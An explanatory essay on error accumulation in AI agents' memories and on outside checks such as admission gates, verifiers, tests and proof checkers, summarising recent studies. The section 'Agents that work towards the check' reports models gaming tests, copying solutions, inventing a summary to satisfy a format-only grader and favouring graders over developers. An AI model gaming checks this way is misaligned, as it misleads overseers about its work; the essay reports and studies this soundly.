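With a stronger coupling, a store's trusted entries can all end up wrong. If the coupling is 0.75 and the other numbers stay the same, this happens when more than 80% of them are wrong at the start. When less than 80% are, the share of wrong entries settles at 40%. Above a coupling of about 0.79, every store ends up entirely wrong.

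### Did the feedback happen in practice?

With the values measured on BIRD, the model predicts that 45% of the agent's trusted entries will be wrong, and 42% were. Without feedback, the same formula predicts 28%, so Asadolahi and colleagues conclude that the agent's errors compounded.

The paper's other results make this conclusion doubtful. The 28% figure is based on an assumed error rate of 32%, which the agent achieved only on questions for which it retrieved no wrongly approved attempts. Those questions may have been easier. An agent without memory got 47.6% of all the questions wrong. If it had graded its answers in the same way, about 43% of its approved answers would have been wrong, even without feedback.

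The coupling between old and new errors may have a similar explanation. If two questions are alike, a model that gets one wrong will often get the other wrong too, whether or not it reads its earlier attempt. The coupling held within the easy, moderate and hard groups of questions, so differences in difficulty between the groups can't explain it. But it was slightly stronger when the researchers counted the eight most similar attempts instead of four, even though the agent had read only four and the others can't have influenced it.

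A direct experiment gives better evidence that grades matter. When Asadolahi and colleagues lowered the grades of entries that had failed checks from outside the model, and changed nothing else, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9%. The agent without memory scored 52.4%, so even a memory with inflated grades was slightly better than none.

### Lessons that endorse the mistake they came from

An agent can also approve a mistake by turning it into advice. *Beyond Self-Reflection* calls this the self-confirmation trap, and its example is the agent that tried a forbidden payment, misread the rejection and saved advice to try again. A case counts as a trap only when the agent made an error during the task and the stored lesson recommends or justifies that error. The same failure could have produced a useful lesson if the agent had noted that the payment failed because the rules forbid it.

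To avoid such traps, *Beyond Self-Reflection* proposes a method called EDV ("execute, distill, verify"). Two different models each attempt a task twice, without seeing each other's work. A third model compares the four attempts and proposes up to three lessons. The first two models then review each lesson separately, and a lesson enters the memory only if both approve. No model sees the correct answer.

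Three people judged the lessons that four methods had stored from customer-service tasks, without knowing which method produced which lesson. Each task had at least one failed attempt.

| How the agent wrote its lessons | Lessons that were traps |
|---|---|
| Reflected on one attempt and stored the result | 22% |
| Judged whether one attempt had succeeded, then drew lessons | 16% |
| Compared four attempts by the same model | 11% |
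| EDV | 5% |

The rate fell by half without a second model. One reason may be that four attempts at a task rarely all go wrong in the same way, so a model that compares them can see an alternative to its mistake.

Another test measured what the review itself adds. People labelled proposed lessons as right or wrong, and the researchers compared ways of choosing which to keep.

| Lessons kept | Share of kept lessons that were right | Right lessons kept | Wrong lessons rejected |
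|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Those reviewer A approved | 90.0% | 90% | 60% |
| Those reviewer B approved | 91.7% | 88% | 68% |
| Those both approved | 96.5% | 82% | 88% |

Reviewer A approved 40% of the wrong lessons and reviewer B approved 32%. If their errors were independent, both would have approved about 13% (0.40 × 0.32) of the wrong lessons. In fact, both approved 12%. The second reviewer therefore added about as much as an independent one would have, which is encouraging given how often different models fail on the same items. The evidence may be thin, though, because the study doesn't report the number of lessons, and the percentages would fit a set with only 25 wrong ones, of which both reviewers approved three. Requiring both approvals also makes the agent lose 18% of its right lessons.

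Removing a trap changes an agent's behavior. In a further experiment, the researchers selected cases in which an agent retrieved a confirmed trap for a new task, and ran the agent 60 times under each of three conditions. With the original lesson, the agent repeated the error in 50% of runs and succeeded in 40%. Without the lesson, it made the error in 30% of runs and succeeded in 55%. With a corrected lesson, it made the error in 20% of runs and succeeded in 65%. Correcting a bad lesson worked better than deleting it, perhaps because the model tends to make this error even without bad advice.

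EDV also helped with new tasks. An agent without memory completed 76.4% of them. The two methods that learned from a single attempt at each task raised this only to 76.5% and 77.9%. Comparing four attempts by one model raised it to 81.1%, and EDV raised it to 85.1%.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from using different models. On the customer-service tasks, EDV scored 88.6% with three different models and 86.6% to 87.1% when one model filled every role. The researchers didn't measure how many traps the single-model versions stored, so the fall from 11% to 5% could come from the separate review, the choice of models or both.

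Earlier mistakes can also influence EDV's reviewers. They review lessons from tasks that they attempted themselves, so they may still hold the misconception that caused an error. Their prompt also puts lessons from earlier tasks in the same section as the official rules. If one of those lessons is wrong, a reviewer might treat it as a rule and approve a new lesson because the two agree.

### Checking facts before they enter the record

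EDV's review is one example of an admission check, which decides whether a new entry may enter the record. Other checks judge an entry by how new, recent or useful it is. But as Zhang and Li (2026) point out in *ConsistencyGate*, a false statement that Alice graduated in 2015 is just as new, recent and useful as the true statement that she graduated in 2012. Their own check therefore asks whether the source supports the entry. A model rates the support for a new fact $m$ in a text $c$ several times, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the check takes the average:

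$$\hat p(m\mid c)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the $k$-th rating. With the recommended settings, the model gives five ratings and the fact enters the record if their average is at least 0.7. If the stock agent's source is the scan that returned 14, "there are 14 boxes" should score close to 1 and "there are 41 boxes" close to 0.

Zhang and Li tested the check on equal numbers of true and false facts, so an agent that stored everything would have a record that was 50% false. On short invented texts, their main model cut the false share to 1.2% and stored every true fact. They treat this as a best case, because the texts were unambiguous and some of the false facts contained the words "which is incorrect".

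Real conversations were harder. One test used 50 pairs of true and false facts from long conversations, and another used 41 pairs of facts about the speakers, such as their jobs. The counts in the table were calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Model | Long conversations: true facts admitted | False facts admitted | Share false | Facts about speakers: true facts admitted | False facts admitted | Share false |
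|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 34.1% | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 | 36.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 18.9% | 38 of 41 | 14 of 41 | 26.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 26 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 29.7% | 39 of 41 | 26 of 41 | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 19.0% | 38 of 41 | 18 of 41 | 32.1% |

Compared with the starting 50%, the share of false facts fell by between 20% and 62%, but the check still made many mistakes in both directions. In the long conversations, it rejected between 32% and 48% of the true facts. Many of these were only implied or spread over several messages, and the check looks for direct support. For example, it rejected a true statement that Calvin went to a car show with his dad, because the show appeared in the memory only as part of a longer sentence about something else. In the test about speakers, two of the four models accepted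 more than half of the false facts. False facts tend to get through when they resemble something true. The check accepted a false statement that two people attended a dance class, because the memory already included one of them attending a class.

Having the model rate each fact ten times instead of once made little difference. On the invented texts, it raised the share of admitted facts that were true by at most about two percentage points. This is what one would expect if the model misjudges the same fact each time.

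### An admission check that locked in falsehood

Chen and colleagues tried a simpler check on an agent that answers one question 150 times from its own stored answers. The check, a majority gate, adds a new answer to the store only if it agrees with most of the eight entries the agent has just read. When nine of the ten starting entries were false, the check made the store less accurate. In a repeat with three models, the stores ended up between 73% and 93% false on average without the check, and 99.4% false with it. The check also removed nearly all the differences between the models.

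This happens because the store starts with nine false entries and one true one. Any eight entries the agent sees include at least seven false ones, so the majority check rejects every true answer and the store never gains a second true entry. Without the check, a few early true answers can shift a store toward true entries, as they did in the Gemma run that ended only 6.9% false.

The check can do this by rejecting only a few answers. If a rejected answer leaves no entry, then judging by the final figures, the check blocked at most a handful of the 150 answers in a typical run. Most of the time the agent agreed with the false majority anyway.

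If nine of the ten starting entries are true instead, the agent never sees more than one false entry at a time, so the check rejects every false answer and the single false entry matters less and less. In the experiment, when the store started out mostly true, the check helped or made no difference for all five models.

### What each check compares a new entry with

The two checks compared new entries with very different material, so their results only appear to contradict each other. ConsistencyGate is designed to compare an entry with the source of the fact. In the tests on real conversations, however, it searched the agent's memory for supporting text. Zhang and Li had already put the correct version of every tested fact into that memory so that the evidence would always be available.

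| | ConsistencyGate on real conversations | Majority gate in a mostly false store |
|---|---|---|
| What the check asks | Does the retrieved text support the new fact? | Does the new answer match most of the retrieved entries? |
| What it compares with | Notes on the conversations, plus the correct facts | The agent's earlier answers, plus ten starting entries |
| How much of that is true | The correct fact is always there | One entry in ten at the start |
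| Result | 19% to 40% of admitted facts false, instead of 50% | 99.4% of the store false |

This difference probably explains most of the contrast. The best evidence is that the majority gate did no harm when most entries were true. The same check, with the same models, can protect or ruin a record depending on what the record already contains.

The checks also test for different things, and nobody has separated the effect of that difference from the effect of the material. Researchers could do so by running ConsistencyGate in a store that is 90% false, or by trying the majority gate on the conversations. ConsistencyGate might do somewhat better than a majority vote in a false store, because the model could detect that the entries conflict and give a middling score. But the true answer would still have less support there than the false one. Chen and colleagues also caution that their check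 is simpler than those in real systems, which consider more than agreement, so its failure doesn't show that every admission check will fail in the same way.

The comparison also shows that a working agent couldn't expect results as good as Zhang and Li's on conversations, because nobody puts the correct facts into its memory before it checks a new one. If the agent saves its sources, it can use ConsistencyGate as designed and compare each new entry with the scan or message it came from. False notes elsewhere in the record then can't affect the result, unless the source is itself a false note.

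In the shop, this comparison would catch the miscopied 41 but not the supplier's wrong figure, because the supplier's message supports the false note. A check that requires direct support could also reject a correct conclusion, such as that 14 boxes will run out on the fifth day, because it appears in no source. Comparing new entries with the record also causes problems when the world changes. If the notes list 14 boxes and a new scan correctly returns 9, a check for agreement would reject the new count because it contradicts everything the agent has stored.

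## What an outside check has to supply

The shop owner could ask a second language model to review the stock agent's notes, or could count the boxes on the shelf. The count depends on what is on the shelf, whereas the second model may make the same mistakes as the agent. Asadolahi and colleagues measured how often agents approve their own wrong answers. They also worked out that an outside check can correct the grades agents give themselves only if its verdicts track the truth and its errors don't follow the agent's own.

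### How much inflation a check can remove

Let $U$ be 1 if an entry is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent grades the entry $r$, and the check scores it $V$. The agent's inflation is $b=r-U$, and the check's error is $\nu=V-U$. Asadolahi and colleagues' Error-Independence Assumption is that $V$ correlates strongly with $U$ and $\nu$ hardly correlates with $b$. A check can meet one condition and fail the other. A coin toss wouldn't repeat the agent's mistakes, but it contains no information about the truth. A stronger model may be right more often than the agent and still go wrong on the same entries.

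Suppose a developer corrects each grade by moving it a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the check's score. The remaining inflation is

$$b'=(1-\alpha)b+\alpha\nu$$

The check's error has two parts, $\nu=\beta b+\eta$. Here $\beta$ is the share of the agent's inflation that the check echoes, and $\eta$ is the check's own noise, which is uncorrelated with $b$. Substituting this gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(b')=\big(1-\alpha(1-\beta)\big)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b)+\alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\eta)$$

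The variance matters because it measures how unevenly the agent inflates its grades. An agent that overrated every entry by the same amount would still rank its entries correctly. With the best choice of $\alpha$, the correction removes this share of the variance:

$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b)}{(1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b)+\mathrm{Var}(\eta)}$$

Let the variance of the inflation be 1 and that of the check's own noise 0.5. A check that echoes 20% of the agent's inflation can remove 0.64/1.14, or 56%. One that echoes 90% can remove only 0.01/0.51, or 2%. Halving the noise would raise the first figure to 72% and the second to just 4%, so making a judge more precise achieves little if it shares the agent's bias. If a check echoes all of the inflation, any correction makes the grades worse. (The formula holds as long as the best $\alpha$ is at most 1, as it is in these examples.)

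### Stronger judges, panels and retrieved evidence

Asadolahi and colleagues compared several checks on 300 answers to factual questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had graded itself. They measured both correlations for each check, then used the check to lower suspicious grades. Before any correction, the agent's grades correlated with the truth at 0.22.

| Check | Correlation with the truth | Correlation of its errors with the agent's inflation | Grades' correlation with the truth after correction |
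|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the same model again | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Same model as a hostile judge | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT judges | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Correct answers | – | – | 0.97 |

Resampling didn't share the agent's bias, but it revealed little about the truth. The larger GPT models were better judges than the smallest one, but their errors followed the agent's more closely, even though they and the agent were trained by different companies. Combining the judges didn't help. The errors of the two strongest had a correlation of 0.69, so together they were worth about 1.2 independent votes. Even when Asadolahi and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the judges' weights, the panel reached only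 0.42 on the first measure and 0.30 on the second. When all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time.

Checking answers against retrieved evidence did far better. It lowered the grades of 123 of the 129 wrong answers that the agent had approved, and none of the 15 right ones. Lowering 123 of these grades at random would have included about 13 of the right answers.

This result is almost too good, and Asadolahi and colleagues don't explain where the documents the verifier used as "external evidence" came from. If someone selected them because they contained the correct answers, the verifier had something close to an answer key, and an agent that has to find its own documents would do worse. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) is easier to assess on this point because it lists everything its verifier receives, including the question,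 the proposed change, the reasons for it and the retrieved passages. It also states that the verifier receives neither the reference answers nor the test scores.

Asadolahi and colleagues also tested whether the two correlations predict which check will help. They selected a check on two thirds of the data and measured its benefit on the rest. Retrieved evidence came out best all three times. But it was the only check that met both conditions, so the test shows mainly that the best check on the first part of the data was also the best on the rest.

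### Finding bad entries without the answers

The BIRD experiment, in which an agent graded its own database queries, is better evidence for what a working agent could do. The method that Asadolahi and colleagues propose, LUCID, changes a stored grade from good to bad if the query fails one of three tests:

- It crashes, takes longer than 30 seconds or gives different results when run twice.
- It returns nothing, although the question expects an answer.
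- It searches for a name or phrase that isn't in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from an earlier task.

LUCID has no access to the correct query, and it never rewrites an entry or calls a model. Its corrections raised the agent's accuracy from 54.0% to 56.9%. The gain was 1.9 percentage points with one ordering of the questions and 3.9 with another. Both gains are statistically significant, though the smaller one only barely.

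LUCID can also do harm, by lowering the grade of a good entry. If correcting a wrong entry gains $g$ on average, demoting a right one costs $h$, and a share $\rho$ of the flagged entries are wrong, then demotion helps when

$$\rho g-(1-\rho)h>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \rho>\frac{h}{g+h}$$

If demoting a correct entry does as much harm as demoting a wrong one does good, demotion helps only when more than half of the flagged entries are wrong. If the harm is three times the benefit, more than three quarters must be wrong. About 46% of stored entries were wrong, compared with 90% of the 649 that LUCID's tests flagged. At that precision, demotion helps unless the harm is at least nine times the benefit.

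The tests miss many wrong entries. The flags came from three stores, and if each held all 1,534 entries, the tests found only about 28% of the wrong ones. The tests' errors are also only partly independent of the agent's, although Asadolahi and colleagues argue that they are independent because the tests depend on how a query behaves. If the agent misreads "customers who ordered in May" as "customers who joined in May", its query will run without errors and return plausible names, so the tests will pass it and the agent will probably approve it too. A missed entry keeps its existing grade, so the miss does no new harm.

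### What each kind of evidence can catch

Different sources of evidence suit different errors. The table applies five of them to the kinds of error that the stock agent can make.

| Evidence | Copying error | Reasoning error | Input error | Stale entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code and tests | If it changes a tested result | Often | Only if the test uses the right facts | If the test uses the current system |
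| Retrieved documents | If they include the original | Rarely | If they come from a separate source | If they are recent enough |
| Instruments | Yes | Only when a prediction comes due | Yes | Yes |
| Proof checkers | No | Yes | No | No |
| People | If they look at the original | If they redo the reasoning | If they know the fact | If they know what has changed |

**Code and tests.** If the stock agent writes a program to predict when the boxes will run out, a test can check that it predicts the fifth day for 14 boxes at three a day. A program with the agent's six-day mistake would fail that test. But if the agent takes the supplier's false count of 41 as the shop's current stock, the program can pass every test and still give the wrong date.

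The evidence a check uses also matters. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compares programs that grade agents' work. One of them, Archipelago, grades from a saved snapshot of the finished product. On one benchmark its error rate was 10.3%, close to the 9.2% of a verifier called Gandalf. On another, Archipelago's rate was 21.8% and Gandalf's was 5.3%. The gap was probably larger there because snapshots work less well when the evidence lies in what the agent's tools did to the environment. For example, a confirmation page for an order doesn't prove that the order reached the supplier's system.

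A document helps only if the agent finds it and applies it to the right case. *WorldFact-Bench* (2026) tested agents that search the web to check whether images agree with facts about the world. Two agents built on a small open model opened a page with enough evidence in 40% and 49% of cases, but selected evidence that matched the right thing, version, place and period in only 27% and 34%. An agent can therefore open a page with the right evidence and still use evidence from, for example, the wrong year. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training an agent to score search results and suppress misleading ones improved accuracy, even though the model that wrote the answers stayed the same. The training relied on a verifier that had the correct answers.

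Documents may also share the model's errors. Developers train language models largely on web pages, so a model may have learned a popular misconception that also appears on the first page it finds. Private records such as delivery notes don't have this problem, but a delivery note can't expose an error in a supplier's message if the supplier produced both from the same faulty database.

An instrument such as the shop's scanner has its own faults, but they have little to do with those of a language model. A new scan can reveal that the agent's count was miscopied, out of date or based on a false message from the supplier. If the count of 14 boxes is right but the agent wrongly concludes that they will last six days, a scan can't reveal the mistake until the shelf is empty on the fifth day. Scanning again with the same scanner also won't reveal a fault that affects every scan.

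The owner can correct errors about things that no instrument measures, such as whether the painters have left the storeroom. But people also give false information, and they often check only what they happen to notice.

### What a proof checker leaves open

Proof checkers are the most reliable check on reasoning. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In practice, a program such as Lean does the checking, and it rejects an invalid step however persuasively an agent argues for it. Lean once had a soundness bug, a fault that undermines this guarantee (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026), but problems more often come from the translation into Lean.

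To use Lean, someone has to translate the claim from ordinary language, and the translation can be wrong. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A correct translation has to specify that the set isn't empty. Without that condition the statement is false, and a checker might expose the error because nobody can prove it. Swapping two parts of the statement is worse, because Lean will accept a one-line proof of the new statement, which doesn't establish the theorem. The theorem requires one point whose value is at least as high as the value at every other point. The swapped version requires only that for every point there is some point whose value is at least as high, and each point satisfies this by itself.

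*From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) reports a March 2026 test of an automated prover called Aristotle on 823 problems from a well-known collection in analysis. Aristotle produced a verified proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formal statements matched the problem, and the rest stated a different theorem.

Translation can even hide the errors that the checker is supposed to find. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In twelve of the unfaithful cases, the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, that kept the Lean version from compiling. The system then revised the Lean version until it compiled, although it had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning. The translation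 was therefore wrong more often where the student was wrong, which the independence condition rules out.

A valid Lean proof of a theorem also doesn't show that a written proof of it is right. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written argument. If the formal statement expresses the theorem correctly, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but by a different argument. If an agent saved the written argument with the note "checked in Lean", the note would be false.

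### When the agent learns only that it failed

An outside check can correctly detect a failure and still leave the agent to guess what went wrong. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, studied logs from Reflexion, in which an agent reads its own critiques of failed attempts before trying again. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old model, and attempted household tasks in ALFWorld. It was told whether each attempt had failed, but not why.

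In 16 of the 50 tasks that led to at least one critique, at least half of the agent's critiques after the first were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 critiques from these 16 tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. It wrote 14 critiques about a tomato and a microwave, although the environment repeated the task before every attempt.

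Dixit and colleagues then had a program search the log for actions that had no effect and actions the agent kept repeating. With this list in the prompt, 86% of critiques named the right object. The new prompt also restated the task, which may explain much of the improvement. The agent still solved only three of the 16 tasks, compared with two when the researchers erased its memory before each attempt. Most of these tasks were too hard for the model, with or without false memories. A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, named the right object every time under ordinary Reflexion but solved only two tasks.

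Critiques stopped changing in 17% of programming problems, where the agent could see which test had failed, compared with 82% of shopping tasks. The two kinds of task differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence because it varied the feedback on the same problems. Models could retry each problem up to ten times. In some runs, a model learned only that its answer was wrong. In others, a second model that had the correct answer, and often the full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with explanations, 26.7 percentage points more than when it learned only that it was wrong. "The count doesn't match the scan of 14" is therefore likely to help the stock agent much more than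 "wrong".

### Models that don't use good feedback

Even with explanations, every model that Jiang and colleagues tested levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback. On AIME, the best models ended 15 to 25 points below that level. A working agent would probably do worse, because these models stopped as soon as they answered correctly and so could never change a right answer to a wrong one.

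Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved, and its labels agreed with human ones 96% of the time. In 63% to 100% of cases, depending on the version and the test, Claude had received clear, accurate feedback and failed to apply it. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two options after learning that those options were wrong. Models did worst on a multiplication task with unfamiliar rules, in which none exceeded 20% after ten rounds.

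The cause is unclear. Models didn't resist feedback more when they were more confident, when a question was about something well known, or when a problem needed more steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Generating 25 new answers and discarding those the model had already tried helped, but accuracy still fell short. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may use feedback better.

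Models can also distort the truth when they explain it. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a critic model the correct answers and had it write lessons for an agent's memory. The critic sometimes kept its own mistaken view, though less often when it had to restate the correct answer first. Its critiques helped in most tests of users' preferences but lowered accuracy on a ranking task, where OpenAI's o4-mini was right 90.0% of the time when it saw similar examples with correct answers, and 80.8% when critiques were added. It therefore seems wise to store the outside verdict next to any lesson the agent draws from it.

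### Tests that are wrong

An outside check can itself be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. OpenAI released it in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second review of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

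Some tests required details that no programmer could have guessed. One imported a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Others tested for features that weren't part of the task. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models struggled with them, so the share of flawed problems in the whole set is probably lower than in this sample. But the flawed problems found in the sample alone make up about 16% of the full 500.

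OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some of the tests let incomplete solutions pass. Human reviewers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review by AI agents under human supervision found it in 4.1%.

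When a test rejects a correct solution, the agent may wrongly record that the method doesn't work and stop using it. If a test accepts an incomplete solution, the agent stores a mistake along with evidence that it passed an outside check. This second error is probably harder to remove, because neither the agent nor its owner has an obvious reason to recheck the entry.

### Agents that work towards the check

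A check can also lose its value because the agent adapts to it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Because copied code could pass the tests, passing no longer showed that the model could solve the problem.

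*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight situations where they could score well by doing something their users wouldn't want. In one, a programming problem had a faulty test, and models wrote code to pass it. In another, the task file was empty, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, after reading that the grader checked only the format, invented a summary of an article that didn't exist. Models in a customer-service role could share the link for rating their work more often with friendly customers than with angry ones, which would skew the ratings even though each one was genuine.

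All the leading models tested did such things in most of the situations. In four pairs of open models, the version with more reinforcement learning for reasoning did them 32% to 170% more often. The increase was largest in programming, where this kind of training often uses automatic tests.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether models care what a grader wants. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style $f$ and that the developer's leadership prefers the opposite. The other learned the reverse. If $G$ stands for the grader's preference and $D$ for the developer's, the grader gap is

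$$\mathrm{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where each term is how often a copy uses style $f$. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader over the developer. In versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, the gap tended to grow as training went on. The later versions' honesty also depended much more on the grader. In one test, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task, and whether a late version kept the promise depended heavily on whether it believed that graders reward honesty or finishing the task.

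This kind of adaptation undermines the independence condition. Suppose a test catches eight of the ten kinds of mistake an agent makes. If training on the test removes those eight, the agent has improved, but the test will miss every mistake that remains. If the agent instead learns to disguise those eight, it hasn't improved, but the test results will look the same. The owner can tell these cases apart only with a check the agent hasn't learned to satisfy, such as an unannounced count of the shelf. Instructions help less than such a check. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues let models decline a task they couldn't complete, or told them not to exploit specific flaws, the gaming became much rarer but didn't stop.

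## When to check, and how to repair what an error has left behind

Counting the shelf takes the owner ten minutes, and an agent that repeated every test before acting would gain little from keeping a record, so someone has to decide which entries to check and when. A check corrects only the entry it tests, and the agent may already have drawn other conclusions from that entry.

### Estimates between position fixes

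Before satellite navigation, a ship's navigator often relied on dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's current position from its last known position and its speed, heading and time sailed since then. Currents and steering errors make the estimate less certain every hour, until the navigator takes a fix by measuring the position again from a landmark or the stars. The stock agent does something similar when it starts from a count of 14 boxes and subtracts three a day.

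Variance, the average squared error, measures this uncertainty. Suppose that each hour of dead reckoning adds one square mile of variance. Four hours after a perfect fix, the variance is 4, which means a typical error of two miles. The navigator now takes an independent fix that also has a variance of 4. The best combination has a variance $P$ given by

$$\frac{1}{P}=\frac{1}{P_1}+\frac{1}{P_2}=\frac14+\frac14=\frac12$$

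so $P$ is 2, and the typical error falls to about 1.4 miles.

Suppose instead that the navigator finds the old estimate copied on another page of the logbook and mistakes it for a fix. The formula still gives a variance of 2, but averaging a number with its copy returns the same number, so the actual variance is still 4. Engineers call this mistake double counting, or sometimes data incest.

The false confidence does harm when a real fix arrives. A navigator who has counted the same estimate four times will calculate a variance of 1 instead of 4. If the fix also has a variance of 4, the navigator will give it a weight of 1/(1+4), or one fifth, when the correct weight is one half. If the fix puts the ship five miles further west, the navigator will move the estimate by one mile instead of 2.5. An agent with "41 boxes" in four notes may give a new scan too little weight in the same way.

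Robots have this problem too. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that combining estimates as if they were independent makes a robot overconfident, and gives the reuse of old maps as one situation in which nobody knows how closely the errors are related. A common remedy is covariance intersection, which *Decentralized State Estimation* (2023) credits to Julier and Uhlmann in 1997. For a single quantity, it replaces the formula above with

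$$\frac{1}{P}=\frac{\omega}{P_1}+\frac{1-\omega}{P_2},\qquad 0\le\omega\le1$$

Two estimates of variance 4 now give a variance of 4, whatever the value of $\omega$. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) shows with a similar example that the method gives no gain in precision when the dependence is unknown. This is safe, but as *State Estimation* (2026) points out, the method treats all sources as totally correlated, so it can't benefit from estimates that are independent. An agent can do better if its record shows where each entry came from, because it can then count copies once and give separate observations their full weight.

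### When to look again at an old entry

Entries go out of date at different speeds. If a fact has a chance $h$ of changing each day and doesn't change back, the chance that a $d$-day-old entry is out of date is

$$1-(1-h)^d$$

Suppose a reliable check costs $c$ and would prevent a loss of $L$ if the entry is wrong. The check is worth making when the chance of an error is higher than $c/L$. If a call to the supplier costs one euro of staff time and an order based on wrong information costs 25 euros, the agent should call when the chance of an error passes 4%. That takes three days for a price that changes on 2% of days and 41 days for a delivery address that changes on 0.1% of days.

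The agent can estimate these rates by counting how often earlier checks in its record found a change. It should also wait to check an entry until it needs to use it, since an outdated price does no harm while nobody is ordering.

An agent can bring an old entry up to date only by making a new observation. If it copies last week's count into this morning's summary, the summary has today's date but the count is still a week old. The record should therefore list the date of each observation separately from the date of writing.

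### Fifteen corrections, early or late

Waiting to correct a false entry does further harm if the agent keeps reusing it. Chen and colleagues tested this by having an agent answer one question 150 times from its own stored answers. Each store began with nine false entries and one true one, and the software added five, 15 or 45 true entries at the start of the run, at even intervals or at the end. The table shows how many runs ended with more than half of the store false.

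| True entries added | Early | Evenly | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Without any added entries, the figure was 47%. Forty-five late entries made no difference to it, while five early ones more than halved it.

Arithmetic explains most of this. Adding 15 true entries to a store of $n$ entries multiplies its false share by $n/(n+15)$. If a store starts with 9 false entries out of 10 and the owner adds 15 true ones before the agent has answered anything, the false share falls to 9 in 25, or 36%. If the owner waits until the agent has added 135 false answers, 144 of the 145 entries are false, and the same 15 corrections lower the share only to 144 in 160, or 90%.

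The agent then widens the difference, because the models copied a false answer much more often when more of the eight entries they read were false. On average, about three of the eight entries drawn are false when 36% of the store is false, and about seven are when 90% is.

The exact percentages are unreliable. Each comes from 15 runs, in which five models worked on the same three companies. When Chen and colleagues accidentally repeated the fifteen-entry experiment, two of the three rates changed by one run. The three companies also seem to have been unusually easy, because in a later set of 44 companies, 79% of runs without added entries ended mostly false. Early corrections lowered the rate by 27 percentage points, less than the 33 or more that the researchers had predicted.

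The order of early, evenly spaced and late corrections is better established. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 44 companies with 45, 75 and 120 added entries, but not with 15. They divided each store's final false share by the highest share it could have reached. With 45 entries, this ratio averaged 59% for early corrections, 67% for evenly spaced ones and 77% for late ones. The order was the same with 75 and 120.

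Early corrections have this advantage because the store never deletes anything, so a correction only adds another entry. If the owner could remove the false entries, or the agent always used the latest verified figure, a late correction might work as well as an early one. A fact that changes also needs later checks, even if it was checked often early on. For the shop, it seems sensible to check a new kind of entry closely when the agent starts using it, and then at intervals based on how fast the fact changes.

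### What remains after a correction

A late check also leaves more to repair. Suppose the agent believes there are 41 boxes and writes that the shop needs no order this week and that the storeroom has no space for paint. When the owner corrects the count, both notes stay in the record.

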